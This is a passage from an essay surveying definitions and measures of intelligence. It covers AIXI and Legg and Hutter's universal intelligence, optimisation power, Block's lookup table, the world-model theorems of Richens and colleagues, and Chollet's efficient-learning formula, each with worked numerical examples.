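2. After each observation and reward, multiply each environment's weight by the probability that it gave to what happened.
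3. For every possible way of acting from now on, work out the expected future reward in each environment and average the results using the current weights.
4. Take the next action of the best plan, then repeat from step 2.

If AIXI faced only the three environments in the table, it would begin about 89 per cent confident that it was in environment 1. Suppose it then observed something that has a probability of 1 per cent in environment 1 and 50 per cent in the other two. Its confidence in environment 1 would fall to 13 per cent, and its confidence in environment 2 would rise to 84 per cent.

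No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$. AIXI's top score also is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that such an agent unsurprisingly gets the maximum score, since the measure is defined as the average that the agent maximises.

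### AIXI with a different reference computer

The toy example reversed the ranking of two ordinary agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the same can happen to AIXI.

One of their proofs relies only on the agent's first action. For an AIXI built for one reference computer, we can define an environment that gives no reward for ever after the action AIXI takes first, and the maximum reward for ever after any other. A computer can simulate this environment, so we can choose weights that give it 99.9 per cent of the total. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, even if it acts at random from then on.

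Leike and Hutter also keep the measure fixed and change the weights inside AIXI. They take any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing, and add a heavily weighted environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it departs. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that departing would go unpunished, because the added environment looks exactly like the normal one to an agent that follows the policy. With suitable weights, AIXI will therefore imitate almost any policy, including one that scores close to the minimum. Similarly, some measure gives an agent that does nothing almost the highest possible score.

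Prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor sees the true next bit of a sequence whether or not it guessed correctly, so changing the reference computer adds only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but bad starting weights can prevent this.

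Leike and Hutter note that bad weights would harm AIXI less if it explored more. But an agent that explores enough to do well eventually in every environment has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. More exploration also wouldn't change the measure, whose scores would still depend on the choice of reference computer.

### Can we choose the right reference computer?

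Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference computer. They proposed using only simple computers and expected that the choice among them would matter little for highly intelligent agents. This is plausible for many everyday comparisons. Leike and Hutter agree that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, since people don't design programming languages with a command for punishing AIXI.

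The difficulty is defining "natural". Markus Müller tried in 2010 by finding which computers other computers can imitate most easily, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to require short translators to and from some standard computer, but this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. It also fails to exclude some of the bad cases. Leike and Hutter's figures imply that an AIXI which sticks to a simple policy until its expected reward falls below 0.001 needs a translator of only 10 bits in one direction and quite a short one in the other. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the partial answer that any suitable class of natural computers must not allow arbitrary weights.

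People could agree on one reference computer, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests for Solomonoff's predictor. The paper calls such a choice a "Schelling point", meaning an option that people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. Agreement would let everyone calculate with the same numbers, as the metre does for length. But unlike changing the unit of length, which never changes which of two objects is longer, changing the reference computer can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

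A stricter policy would be to accept only comparisons that hold for every reference computer. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists who study Kolmogorov complexity normally prove only results of this kind. But this policy would rule out every claim that one agent is more intelligent than another. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents earn different rewards in any environment, each does better than the other in some environment, so either can be ranked higher by putting enough weight on the right environment.

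*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The weights could instead reflect what people want to know. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?* suggests giving more weight to science than to abstract art, and more to our solar system than to the inside of a black hole. This would give up some of the neutrality that attracted Legg and Hutter to simplicity, but it would make the choice of weights explicit and open to debate.

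Any practical test has to make some such choice. Legg and Hutter propose testing an agent on a large sample of environments, with a substitute for $K$ that also counts running time and can therefore be calculated. They cite a related test that already exists, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, in which people continue sequences such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x". (The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that runs forwards through every other letter.) The test uses only questions for which one explanation is much simpler than the rest, which makes it less sensitive to the choice of reference computer. But it tests only prediction, so it doesn't measure how well anyone acts.

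### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a way to measure success without a list of environments. *Optimisation power* measures how small a target an agent hits. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it reached. Then

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

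An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes counts as 10 bits, and each further bit halves that fraction. A Rubik's Cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ positions, so someone who solves one from a random position achieves about 65 bits. A person picking outcomes at random would need about 1,024 attempts on average to get 10 bits, and could never expect to get 65.

A lottery winner may hit a target of 1 in 10 million, or 23 bits, without any skill, so the measure has to be applied to many attempts. The number of bits also depends on which outcomes count as possible. A thermostat that keeps a room within a one-degree band achieves 5.6 bits if the temperature could otherwise have been anywhere in a 50-degree range, but 4.3 bits if the range was 20 degrees. Counting every arrangement of the air molecules would give a different number. Somebody therefore has to choose how to count outcomes,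 just as Legg and Hutter have to choose weights for environments.

Optimisation power at a single task is also weak evidence of generality. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*. "Cross-domain" excludes the bee and the beaver, and he includes "efficient" because of a problem with money.

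### The person given a fortune

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, explains the problem in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. He concludes that we should divide an agent's optimisation power by the resources it uses:

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

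The example clearly counts against Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, but it is less clear that it counts against their formula. The forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* raises the same objection with a billion dollars, and a commenter replies that money is part of the environment. The formula scores only the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and tests the same policy in every environment, rich or poor. Receiving a fortune changes a person's environment but not her policy, so her score stays the same. The paralysed person's score doesn't fall either, because his body is also outside the policy.

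The post answers that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person rather than the environment. The formula does treat strength as part of the environment, since an algorithm has no muscles. Charisma is harder to classify, because it consists partly of social skills that an algorithm could have. Human intelligence also depends on a physical body, and the brain has no obvious boundary between policy and environment.

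The post suggests instead that intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans as well as carry them out, whereas money and charisma mostly help carry them out. This distinction is close to McCarthy's "computational part" and deals with the fortune without any division.

### Dividing by money, computing power or knowledge

Division may still seem fairer when two agents achieve the same thing and one uses far more resources. MIRI gives this as its reason for adopting the ratio, and admits that the resulting definition is imprecise. The definition is hard to make precise even when the only resource is money. Suppose a woman with 1,000 dollars can reach an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. With a million dollars, she can reach the best 1 in a million, or about 20 bits. Her score falls from 0.01 bits per dollar to 0.00002, so by this measure having more money makes her 500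 times less intelligent. The ratio gives the right answer only if bits rise in proportion to spending.

A better test would give everyone the same budget and compare what they achieve. But if one person does better with $1,000 and another does better with $1 million, neither is simply more intelligent. This could happen because running a market stall and running a company take different skills.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of intelligence should include how efficiently a system uses computing power. McCarthy would say that we can learn something about intelligence from efficiency, since he took the enormous amounts of computation in chess programs as a sign that their designers didn't understand how to play chess efficiently. Legg and Hutter would leave efficiency out of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would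 call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They think researchers should care about how much intelligence an algorithm produces per unit of computation, but as a separate quantity.

The rat and the thermostat are both good arguments against simply dividing bits by operations. The thermostat gets about 5 bits from a single comparison, so it probably scores higher than every human on bits per operation. Requiring a system to work across domains excludes the thermostat, but the ratio can still favour other systems that have modest abilities and use very little computation.

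A fixed computing budget works better here too. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that universal intelligence ignores the agent's computation, while AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI, limits both the length of the programs it considers and the time they may take at each step. We could compare what agents achieve within such limits. A company could use the results to choose which system to run on its computers, whereas Legg and Hutter's original measure would identify the system that would do best if computing cost nothing.

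Knowledge is the hardest resource to divide out. The person with the Rubik's Cube leaflet achieves the same 65 bits as the one who worked out the method. Legg and Hutter write that an agent able to deal with a difficult problem immediately is showing experience more than intelligence, which suggests that we should subtract what the agent already knew, or divide by it. But the forum post points out that people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. We would also need a unit for knowledge and an exchange rate between facts, dollars and computer operations. Definitions based on efficient learning are attempts to supply the unit.

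### When nobody knows the goal

All these measures assume that we know the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter decide in advance what earns reward, but an agent may have a different goal. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to get as little reward as possible. It gets the lowest possible score, although its task is exactly as hard as AIXI's and reversing the rewards would turn one into the other. Similarly, someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player or may be skilled at losing on purpose.

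The alternative is to infer the goal from behaviour, which means estimating the agent's skill at the same time. Suppose a man takes 30 minutes to walk to a hospital through a park when a direct road would have taken 20. He may be a poor navigator who wanted to get there quickly, or an excellent one who likes parks. His walk also fits the theory that his goal was to take exactly the steps he took, which would make him perfectly skilled at achieving it.

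If we allow goals like the last one, everything gets a perfect score. A stone on a floor of 1,024 tiles achieves 10 bits of optimisation if its goal is to lie on tile 517. One remedy is to subtract the length of the goal's description from the score. Naming one tile out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so the stone's net score is zero. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger on tile 517 from twenty different starting points achieves 200 bits for the same 10-bit goal, a net score of 190. If you put the stone on twenty different tiles, it stays there each time, so you would need a new goal for each tile.

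A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from twenty starting points would do as well as the robot. Sutton's test helps here, because we can predict the marble's movements from gravity just as well as from a goal, so we gain nothing by saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom.

Even so, no amount of watching can tell us whether the robot wants to reach the charger and chooses its actions well, or wants to stay away from the charger and always chooses the worst action for that goal. Both accounts predict the same movements in every situation, and the second takes only a few more words to state. We reject the second because we assume that things with goals are at least fairly good at pursuing them, but how good they are is what we wanted to measure. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* finds that writers disagree about how competence is related to having a goal.

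We might avoid the problem by measuring something that helps with almost any goal. Money, energy, information and freedom of action are useful to a hospital, a criminal gang and a chess club alike, so an agent that reliably acquires them is probably capable, whatever it wants. Acquiring them is a fairly good sign of intelligence, but if we defined intelligence this way, a brilliant hermit would be unintelligent for wanting very little, and solving a maths problem would not count as intelligent. The definition would also conflict with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, because an agent that wanted to cease to exist as soon as possible would count as unintelligent however cleverly it pursued that goal.

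Researchers might learn more about the robot by examining its internals. If it stored the charger's position and used this to plan a route, that would be good evidence for the ordinary account of what it wants. A purely behavioural definition excludes such evidence.

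## Whether success at goals requires internal representations

The examples of the giant lookup table and the paralysed person suggest that a system can succeed at goals without good representations, or have good representations without succeeding. If the two always went together, the goal-based and representation-based definitions would pick out the same systems. Researchers could then use whichever was easier to measure, and excluding evidence from inside a system would do little harm.

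### Block's lookup table

Ned Block described the table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Imagine programmers with unlimited time who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense, whatever the other person types. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with everything typed so far. The judge can't tell the machine from an intelligent person. Block's argument is then:

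1. If intelligence depended only on behaviour, a machine that would respond as sensibly as an intelligent person to any remark would be intelligent too.
2. The machine would respond that sensibly.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because it only looks up lines that other people thought of.
4. So intelligence does not depend only on behaviour.

Legg and Hutter would reject step 3 because they give a lookup table full credit for what it achieves. But they would then have to count the machine as highly intelligent, even though a patient child could carry out its search. Most people would credit the programmers instead, just as they credit a clever remark heard over the telephone to the person who made it.

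Another reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose each of the judge's remarks has ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are then $10^{30}$ possible remarks and $10^{90}$ possible sequences of three, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Coelho Mollo gives the table little weight for this reason. He also offers his own account as a working characterisation, which should be expected to fail in some contrived cases. Doctors similarly treat a high temperature as a sign of infection, although a patient can fake one by putting the thermometer in hot tea.

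This is a good defence of behaviour as a sign of intelligence, but it doesn't refute Block's conclusion about definitions. The size of the table matters instead because it means that any real machine that converses that well must work out most of its replies, not look them up as Block's machine does. It may or may not use representations to do so.

### The paralysed person

Suppose a man can't move, even to blink. He recognises his visitors, follows their conversation and works out that his nephew is lying about money. He represents his environment very well but achieves nothing. He is intelligent under the representation-based definition as it stands, but not under a definition based on actual behaviour.

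Coelho Mollo suggests two grounds for calling such a person intelligent. The first is that he belongs to a kind whose members typically behave intelligently, but that can't be enough, because a person in a deep coma belongs to the same kind. The second, better ground is that he may still be disposed to behave intelligently, even though he can't show it. Universal intelligence treats the case similarly, by scoring the agent's policy and counting the body as part of the environment.

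However, not every disposition can count. The man would answer questions if surgeons repaired his nerves, but a stone would also answer questions if somebody replaced its inside with a working brain. To exclude the stone, a behavioural definition has to allow repairs to nerves and muscles but not to whatever does the thinking, so it needs at least a rough idea of where in the system the intelligence is. And since the man does nothing, the evidence that he still has the disposition has to come from his brain or his past.

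Defining intelligence by dispositions doesn't help with Block's machine, which is disposed to give a sensible reply to anything.

### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks used real robots to argue that representations are unnecessary. Earlier mobile robots typically built a model of the room from their sensors, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was slow, and the plan could fail if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks described robots with several layers of control, each linking sensors to movement on its own:

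- The lowest layer used sonar to turn the robot away from nearby objects and stop it before a collision.
- The second layer made it wander by choosing a new direction from time to time.
- The third layer looked for a distant place and steered towards it.

A higher layer could override some of a lower layer's signals, but the lower layer otherwise kept running. If a person stepped in front of a robot that was heading for the far side of the room, the lowest layer made it swerve, and the third layer then corrected its course. The robot moved sensibly through a busy room, although no part of it stored a map or a complete plan. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that the robot could sense a chair again instead of remembering where it was.

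The robots show that sensible movement doesn't require a central world model, but it's less clear that they had no representations. A sonar reading carries information about distance, the robot uses it for that reason, and it can be wrong if a soft curtain absorbs the sound. This arguably makes it a representation in the sense used here. Brooks denied that the numbers passing between his layers were representations, but he had in mind the symbols of traditional AI, which must meet a much stricter standard.

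Sensing the world again also works only for things within range. The visitor outside the railway station can't see that the bridge is closed, so to avoid it she has to remember a warning or ask somebody.

### Bodies and living things

Supporters of *embodied* views stress how much intelligent behaviour depends on the body and its surroundings. For example, a cook who lays out her ingredients in order doesn't have to remember what comes next. Coelho Mollo agrees that people and animals often store information outside their heads, in landmarks, maps and even other living beings, and that what counts as flexible behaviour depends on what a body can do. This limits how much internal representations can explain. But the cook still has to know what the row of ingredients means, so the layout reduces her need for internal representations without removing it.

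*Enactive* views go further and treat cognition as fundamentally the way a living thing maintains itself and its boundary with the environment, which bacteria and plants also do. Some forms of cognition may then involve no representations. Coelho Mollo objects that this standard would make most of biology part of cognitive science. Self-maintenance is also a poor guide to intelligence, since a person's liver helps to maintain her but doesn't make her more intelligent.

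The neuroscientist John Krakauer (not the David Krakauer who discussed the Rubik's Cube) describes intelligence as "competence without comprehension" and holds that it doesn't need representations, which he reserves for comprehension. His disagreement with people who define intelligence by representations is partly about words. Someone who thinks understanding a problem is the most important part of intelligence can accept much of what he believes about competence and still use that definition.

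### Which representations would help

Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. A city fox could meet all four conditions. Its behaviour is general if it finds food in woods, gardens and bins, and flexible if it tips over a bin when it can't open the lid. It is goal-directed because these actions suit the goal of eating, and adaptive if the fox avoids a garden where a dog chased it last week. The phrase "often enough" rules out systems that succeed only by luck. Deep Blue doesn't count as intelligent on this account because it could only play chess.

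He then asks what explains such behaviour. Cognitive scientists usually answer that intelligent systems process representations, but he finds this too broad, because representations also help to explain perceptual biases, fixed routines and other rigid behaviour. A frog may represent any small, dark, moving thing as food, yet it may keep snapping at pellets that a researcher dangles on a thread. So having representations can't by itself distinguish intelligent behaviour from other behaviour.

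He therefore works out which kinds of representation would produce the four features. To be general, a system must be able to use stored information in different circumstances. To be adaptive, it must revise that information after experience, and to be flexible, it must combine the information in new ways. To be goal-directed, it needs processes that guide it towards its goals, whether or not it represents those goals explicitly.

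In language, a few words can be combined into many sentences. 20 names and 10 verbs give $20 \times 10 \times 20 = 4{,}000$ sentences of the form "Anna chased Ben", and anyone who understands that sentence also understands "Ben chased Anna". Coelho Mollo doesn't think thought has to work exactly this way. It may be enough to have parts that are only roughly separate and keep roughly the same meaning in different contexts, so neural networks could have them too. Maps may be enough for navigation or dealing with a social group, and simpler structures may be enough for less flexible behaviour.

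On this view, the two definitions classify the most flexible systems in largely the same way and the others differently. That is plausible, but the argument shows only that reusable, recombinable representations would help produce flexible behaviour. Coelho Mollo calls his explanation partial and allows that other systems may work differently.

### The case for leaving representation out

Other philosophers do think intelligence requires representations. Alex Grzankowski, inspired by Fred Dretske, has recently argued that a system is intelligent only if it has representations with meaning and that meaning helps cause its behaviour. Testing only a language model's answers can't show that it meets either condition, so on this view such tests give no reason to call the model intelligent.

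*Beyond representation*, published in the journal *Synthese* in 2025, rejects both conditions and suggests that the first may reflect human-centred thinking. A conference abstract, *Rethinking intelligence*, makes the same case with two arguments. The first is that "mental representation" is a problematic scientific concept, so a definition of intelligence that relied on it would be problematic too. The abstract adds that many definitions in psychology, neuroscience and AI do not rely on it.

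Other definitions of intelligence do without representation. This is the stronger objection to requiring it, because a good definition should respect how scientists use the word "intelligence". The difficulty of the concept of representation is a weaker objection, since biologists made good use of the concept of a gene long before they knew what genes were made of.

The second argument depends on the difference between a state and its meaning. The visitor's belief about the bridge is a state of her brain, and that state moves her legs. Its meaning, that the bridge is at the end of Mill Street, doesn't seem to have any additional effect on their movement. If intelligence required meanings to cause behaviour, and meanings never did, nobody would be intelligent.

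That would be a serious problem for Dretske's version, but a definition can require less. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations, they predicted its new moves from the board the edited state stood for. The meaning helped explain the network's behaviour, whether or not it was a separate cause. According to the abstract, researchers assign such meanings for practical reasons. Even so, a state can be a representation in the sense used here if training or evolution led the system to rely on it because of the information it carried.

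The abstract proposes judging intelligence by behavioural success, the complexity of the mechanism and the conditions under which the system learns. This proposal drops representation as a criterion but is not purely behavioural, because the mechanism is internal to the system.

### The good regulator theorem

Whether a system could succeed widely without a model of its environment is partly a mathematical question. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to answer it in 1970 with a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A *regulator* responds to the states of a system in order to keep some outcome steady. They measured steadiness by the outcome's entropy,

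$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

Conant and Ashby's result is much weaker than their paper's title. If a regulator responds to the same state in different ways, it can always use one of those responses every time without increasing the entropy. So there is always a best regulator with one fixed response to each state. They called this fixed rule a model of the system.

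But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the rule can be trivial. Suppose a box is outdoors in a place where it rains half the time. If the lid is open, the inside is wet half the time, so the entropy of its state is 1 bit. If the lid is always closed, the inside is always dry and the entropy is zero. "Keep the lid closed" is therefore a perfect regulator, but it is the same response to all weather and contains no information about it. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a box that was always full of water would have zero entropy too.

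### What coping with change reveals

Richens and Everitt prove a more informative theorem about agents that cope with changes to their environment. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected result falls short of the best possible. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't alter the parts of the environment on which its success depends.
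- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- Researchers can change any relevant variable, for example by fixing its value, or make such changes at random with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which change they have made, or with what probability they will make it.
- The agent has low regret after every such change.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the agent's decisions are enough to work out the causal links among all the variables that affect its success, and how strong those links are. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how uncertain the result is but never its average. The recovered causal model is exact if the decisions are optimal. If they are slightly worse, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

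A small example shows how decisions reveal probabilities. A skipper gains 1 point by sailing in good weather, loses 1 by sailing into a storm and gets nothing if she stays in port. She should therefore sail if the chance of a storm is below one half. Suppose it is normally $p$, and imagine that researchers can cause a storm at will. They tell her that they will do so with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone, which makes the total chance $q + (1-q)p$. If she switches from sailing to staying at $q = 0.375$, then

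$$0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5, \quad \text{so } p = 0.2$$

The researchers have learned that storms normally have a 20 per cent chance, although she never told them. They can repeat the procedure after lowering the air pressure. If she now switches at a smaller $q$, her decisions reflect that low pressure makes storms more likely. If they force down only the barometer's needle, she should switch at 0.375 as before, because the needle doesn't cause storms.

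Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. She has to judge their risks without first experimenting on them. To do this well after any such change, she must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

Conversely, an agent with an approximate causal model can find decisions with low regret. But the theorem assumes an agent that copes well with every possible change, and no real doctor does. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change the environment, but don't prove it.

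### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. The way the environment responds to actions stays the same, while the agent's goals vary. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen, turning on the dishwasher in the next time step, and eventually returning to the charger. It may also allow alternative sequences. The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

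The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the state fully and doesn't choose at random. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its *failure rate*. An observer who can see only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability $P$ that any action in any state leads to any other state, with an error of at most

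$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the failure rate is 0.1. The largest possible error is about 0.22 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, the error is no more than 0.065 at a depth of 1,001. But for a rare event with a true probability of 0.001, the error can be nearly five times the probability itself at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1. A very capable agent can therefore still know little about unlikely dangers.

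For example, suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's pushes. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a choice between two goals, each involving ten pushes. If the robot first moves left, the door must open at most $r$ times. If it first moves right, the door must open more than $r$ times. The robot can't affect the door's chances, so it should choose whichever result is more likely.

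| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The observer repeats the offer with different values of $r$ and sees the robot switch from right to left at 7. If the robot always chooses optimally, this puts the door's chance of opening between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 70, which narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704. A less competent robot may choose the slightly worse goal, so its switching point gives a wider range. Repeating the procedure for every action and state recovers a model of the whole environment.

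Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models still had low average errors, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. A robot that must open a door by pushing one of two buttons once only needs to pick the button that works more often. It makes the same choice whether the buttons work 51 and 49 per cent of the time or 99 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of a given probability. A thermostat that only reacts to the current temperature can therefore do its job without a model of the house.

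*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent can't escape the theorem by acting at random if its failure rate is below one half. At $r = 7$, a robot that tossed a fair coin between left and right would succeed half the time, compared with 62 per cent for the best robot. To keep its failure rate within 10 per cent, a robot has to go left at least 74 per cent of the time, and one can still infer from that preference which result is more likely. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

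Coping with new goals requires less knowledge than coping with a changed environment. A skipper could plan many voyages knowing only that low barometer readings and storms go together. If somebody tampers with the barometer, she also needs to know that the weather affects the reading and not the reverse.

### Is the recovered model a representation?

People use "world model" for several different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions models of how states change, video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a list of approximate probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another. When they write that an agent "contains" such a model, they mean that an observer could calculate it from the agent's policy.

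Philosophers usually require more of a representation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a good account of what neural networks represent should separate meaning from mere correlation and explain how representations can be wrong. It should also identify which internal states are representations and help predict the effects of changing them. The theorem does none of this, since it uses only the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

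Suppose a table like Block's listed the best action for every goal and every history in the robot's environment. A machine that looked up its actions in this table would meet all the theorem's conditions, and the observer could calculate the same model from its choices. The theorem therefore can't distinguish the table from an agent that thinks about doors. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the policy and the model are informationally equivalent, but working out the probabilities from the table would take many queries, while a robot with a model could use them at once.

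Some philosophers hold that a state represents something if its structure corresponds to the structure of what it represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) explores what this would require of systems that deal only in text. The theorem guarantees that the environment's structure can be recovered from the agent's choices. But the correspondence might exist only in the pattern of those choices across many goals, and not in any internal state of the agent.

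A better argument for agents that people could build combines the theorem with the size of the table. With only 10 possible subgoals, there are 1,000 sequences of three. Since a goal may offer any set of these sequences as alternatives, there are about $10^{301}$ goals, and the table would need entries for all of them. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete model needs only $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ probabilities, and an agent could use it to plan for any of the goals. A real agent that handled so many goals would need some compact way of producing its choices, and a reusable model is the most obvious one.

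This makes it likely that very general agents have representations in the full sense, though some other compact method might exist. The conclusion depends on success across a huge range of goals. The proof uses only a few goals for each probability, and a small table could store the right choices for those.

Even if every very general agent had a good model, the two definitions could still rank agents differently. An agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail at goals that a less knowledgeable agent achieves. The goal-based definition would rank the first agent as less intelligent than the second, but the representation-based definition could rank it as more intelligent.

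## Intelligence as efficient learning

Another family of definitions measures how efficiently a system learns. These definitions rank an agent that worked everything out in an afternoon above one that practised for years or got its model from its designers, even if both succeed at the same goals using equally good models.

### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system as skilled as they want by building in knowledge of the task or giving it more training data.

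Chollet points out that with unlimited data, even a crude program could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. It would store millions of situations from the game, with a good action for each, and in a new situation copy the action from the most similar one. He thought the neural networks of the time worked in much the same way. One of them, OpenAI Five, beat top Dota 2 players after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

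If a person plays chess very well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its engineers did the thinking and wrote the results into the program. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof. Under his definition, a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else therefore has almost no intelligence. Legg and Hutter also give it a low score, but only because it fails at everything else. A combination of a thousand such programs, each for a different game, would score higher on their measure of universal intelligence, but Chollet would still credit the engineers with the skill.

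### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks $T$ over which we compare systems. For human-like intelligence, it would be tasks that people can learn.
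- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it.
- $C$ is a *curriculum*, the series of situations and feedback that the system goes through in training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to the required skill, so a learner that often fails gets less credit.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is the *generalisation difficulty*, or how far a good solution goes beyond what was enough in training.
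- $P_T$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system already contained at the start.
- $E_{T,C}$ is *experience*, the relevant new information that the system received in training.

The last three are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and all use Kolmogorov complexity. To find the generalisation difficulty, take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, add the system's initial state, and ask how much of the solution they leave unexplained. (Chollet's wording calls this the explained part, but his formula gives the unexplained part.)

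Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both examples is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 then turns out to be true, that rule fails, but a longer program that stored both examples and gave each new number the label of the nearest example would succeed. The task has some generalisation difficulty because the simplest rule that fits the known examples fails on the new one.

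### Ten games or ten million

Now imagine two systems that reach the same score at a new game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, both systems start with 200 of those bits, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Each game gives the fast learner 80 bits of useful new information, so its experience is $10 \times 80 / 1{,}000 = 0.8$. Each game gives the slow learner 1 bit on average, so its experience is $10^7 / 1{,}000 = 10{,}000$. Leaving out the common factors $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$, they score

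$$\frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

The formula counts information as new until the system absorbs it, so the slow learner can receive far more than 1,000 bits. The slow learner scores 10,000 times lower rather than a million times lower because the formula counts useful information instead of games. Repeating a lesson that a system has already learned does not lower its score.

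For Deep Blue, the priors are close to 1 and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0, so the fraction is close to 0 however well it plays.

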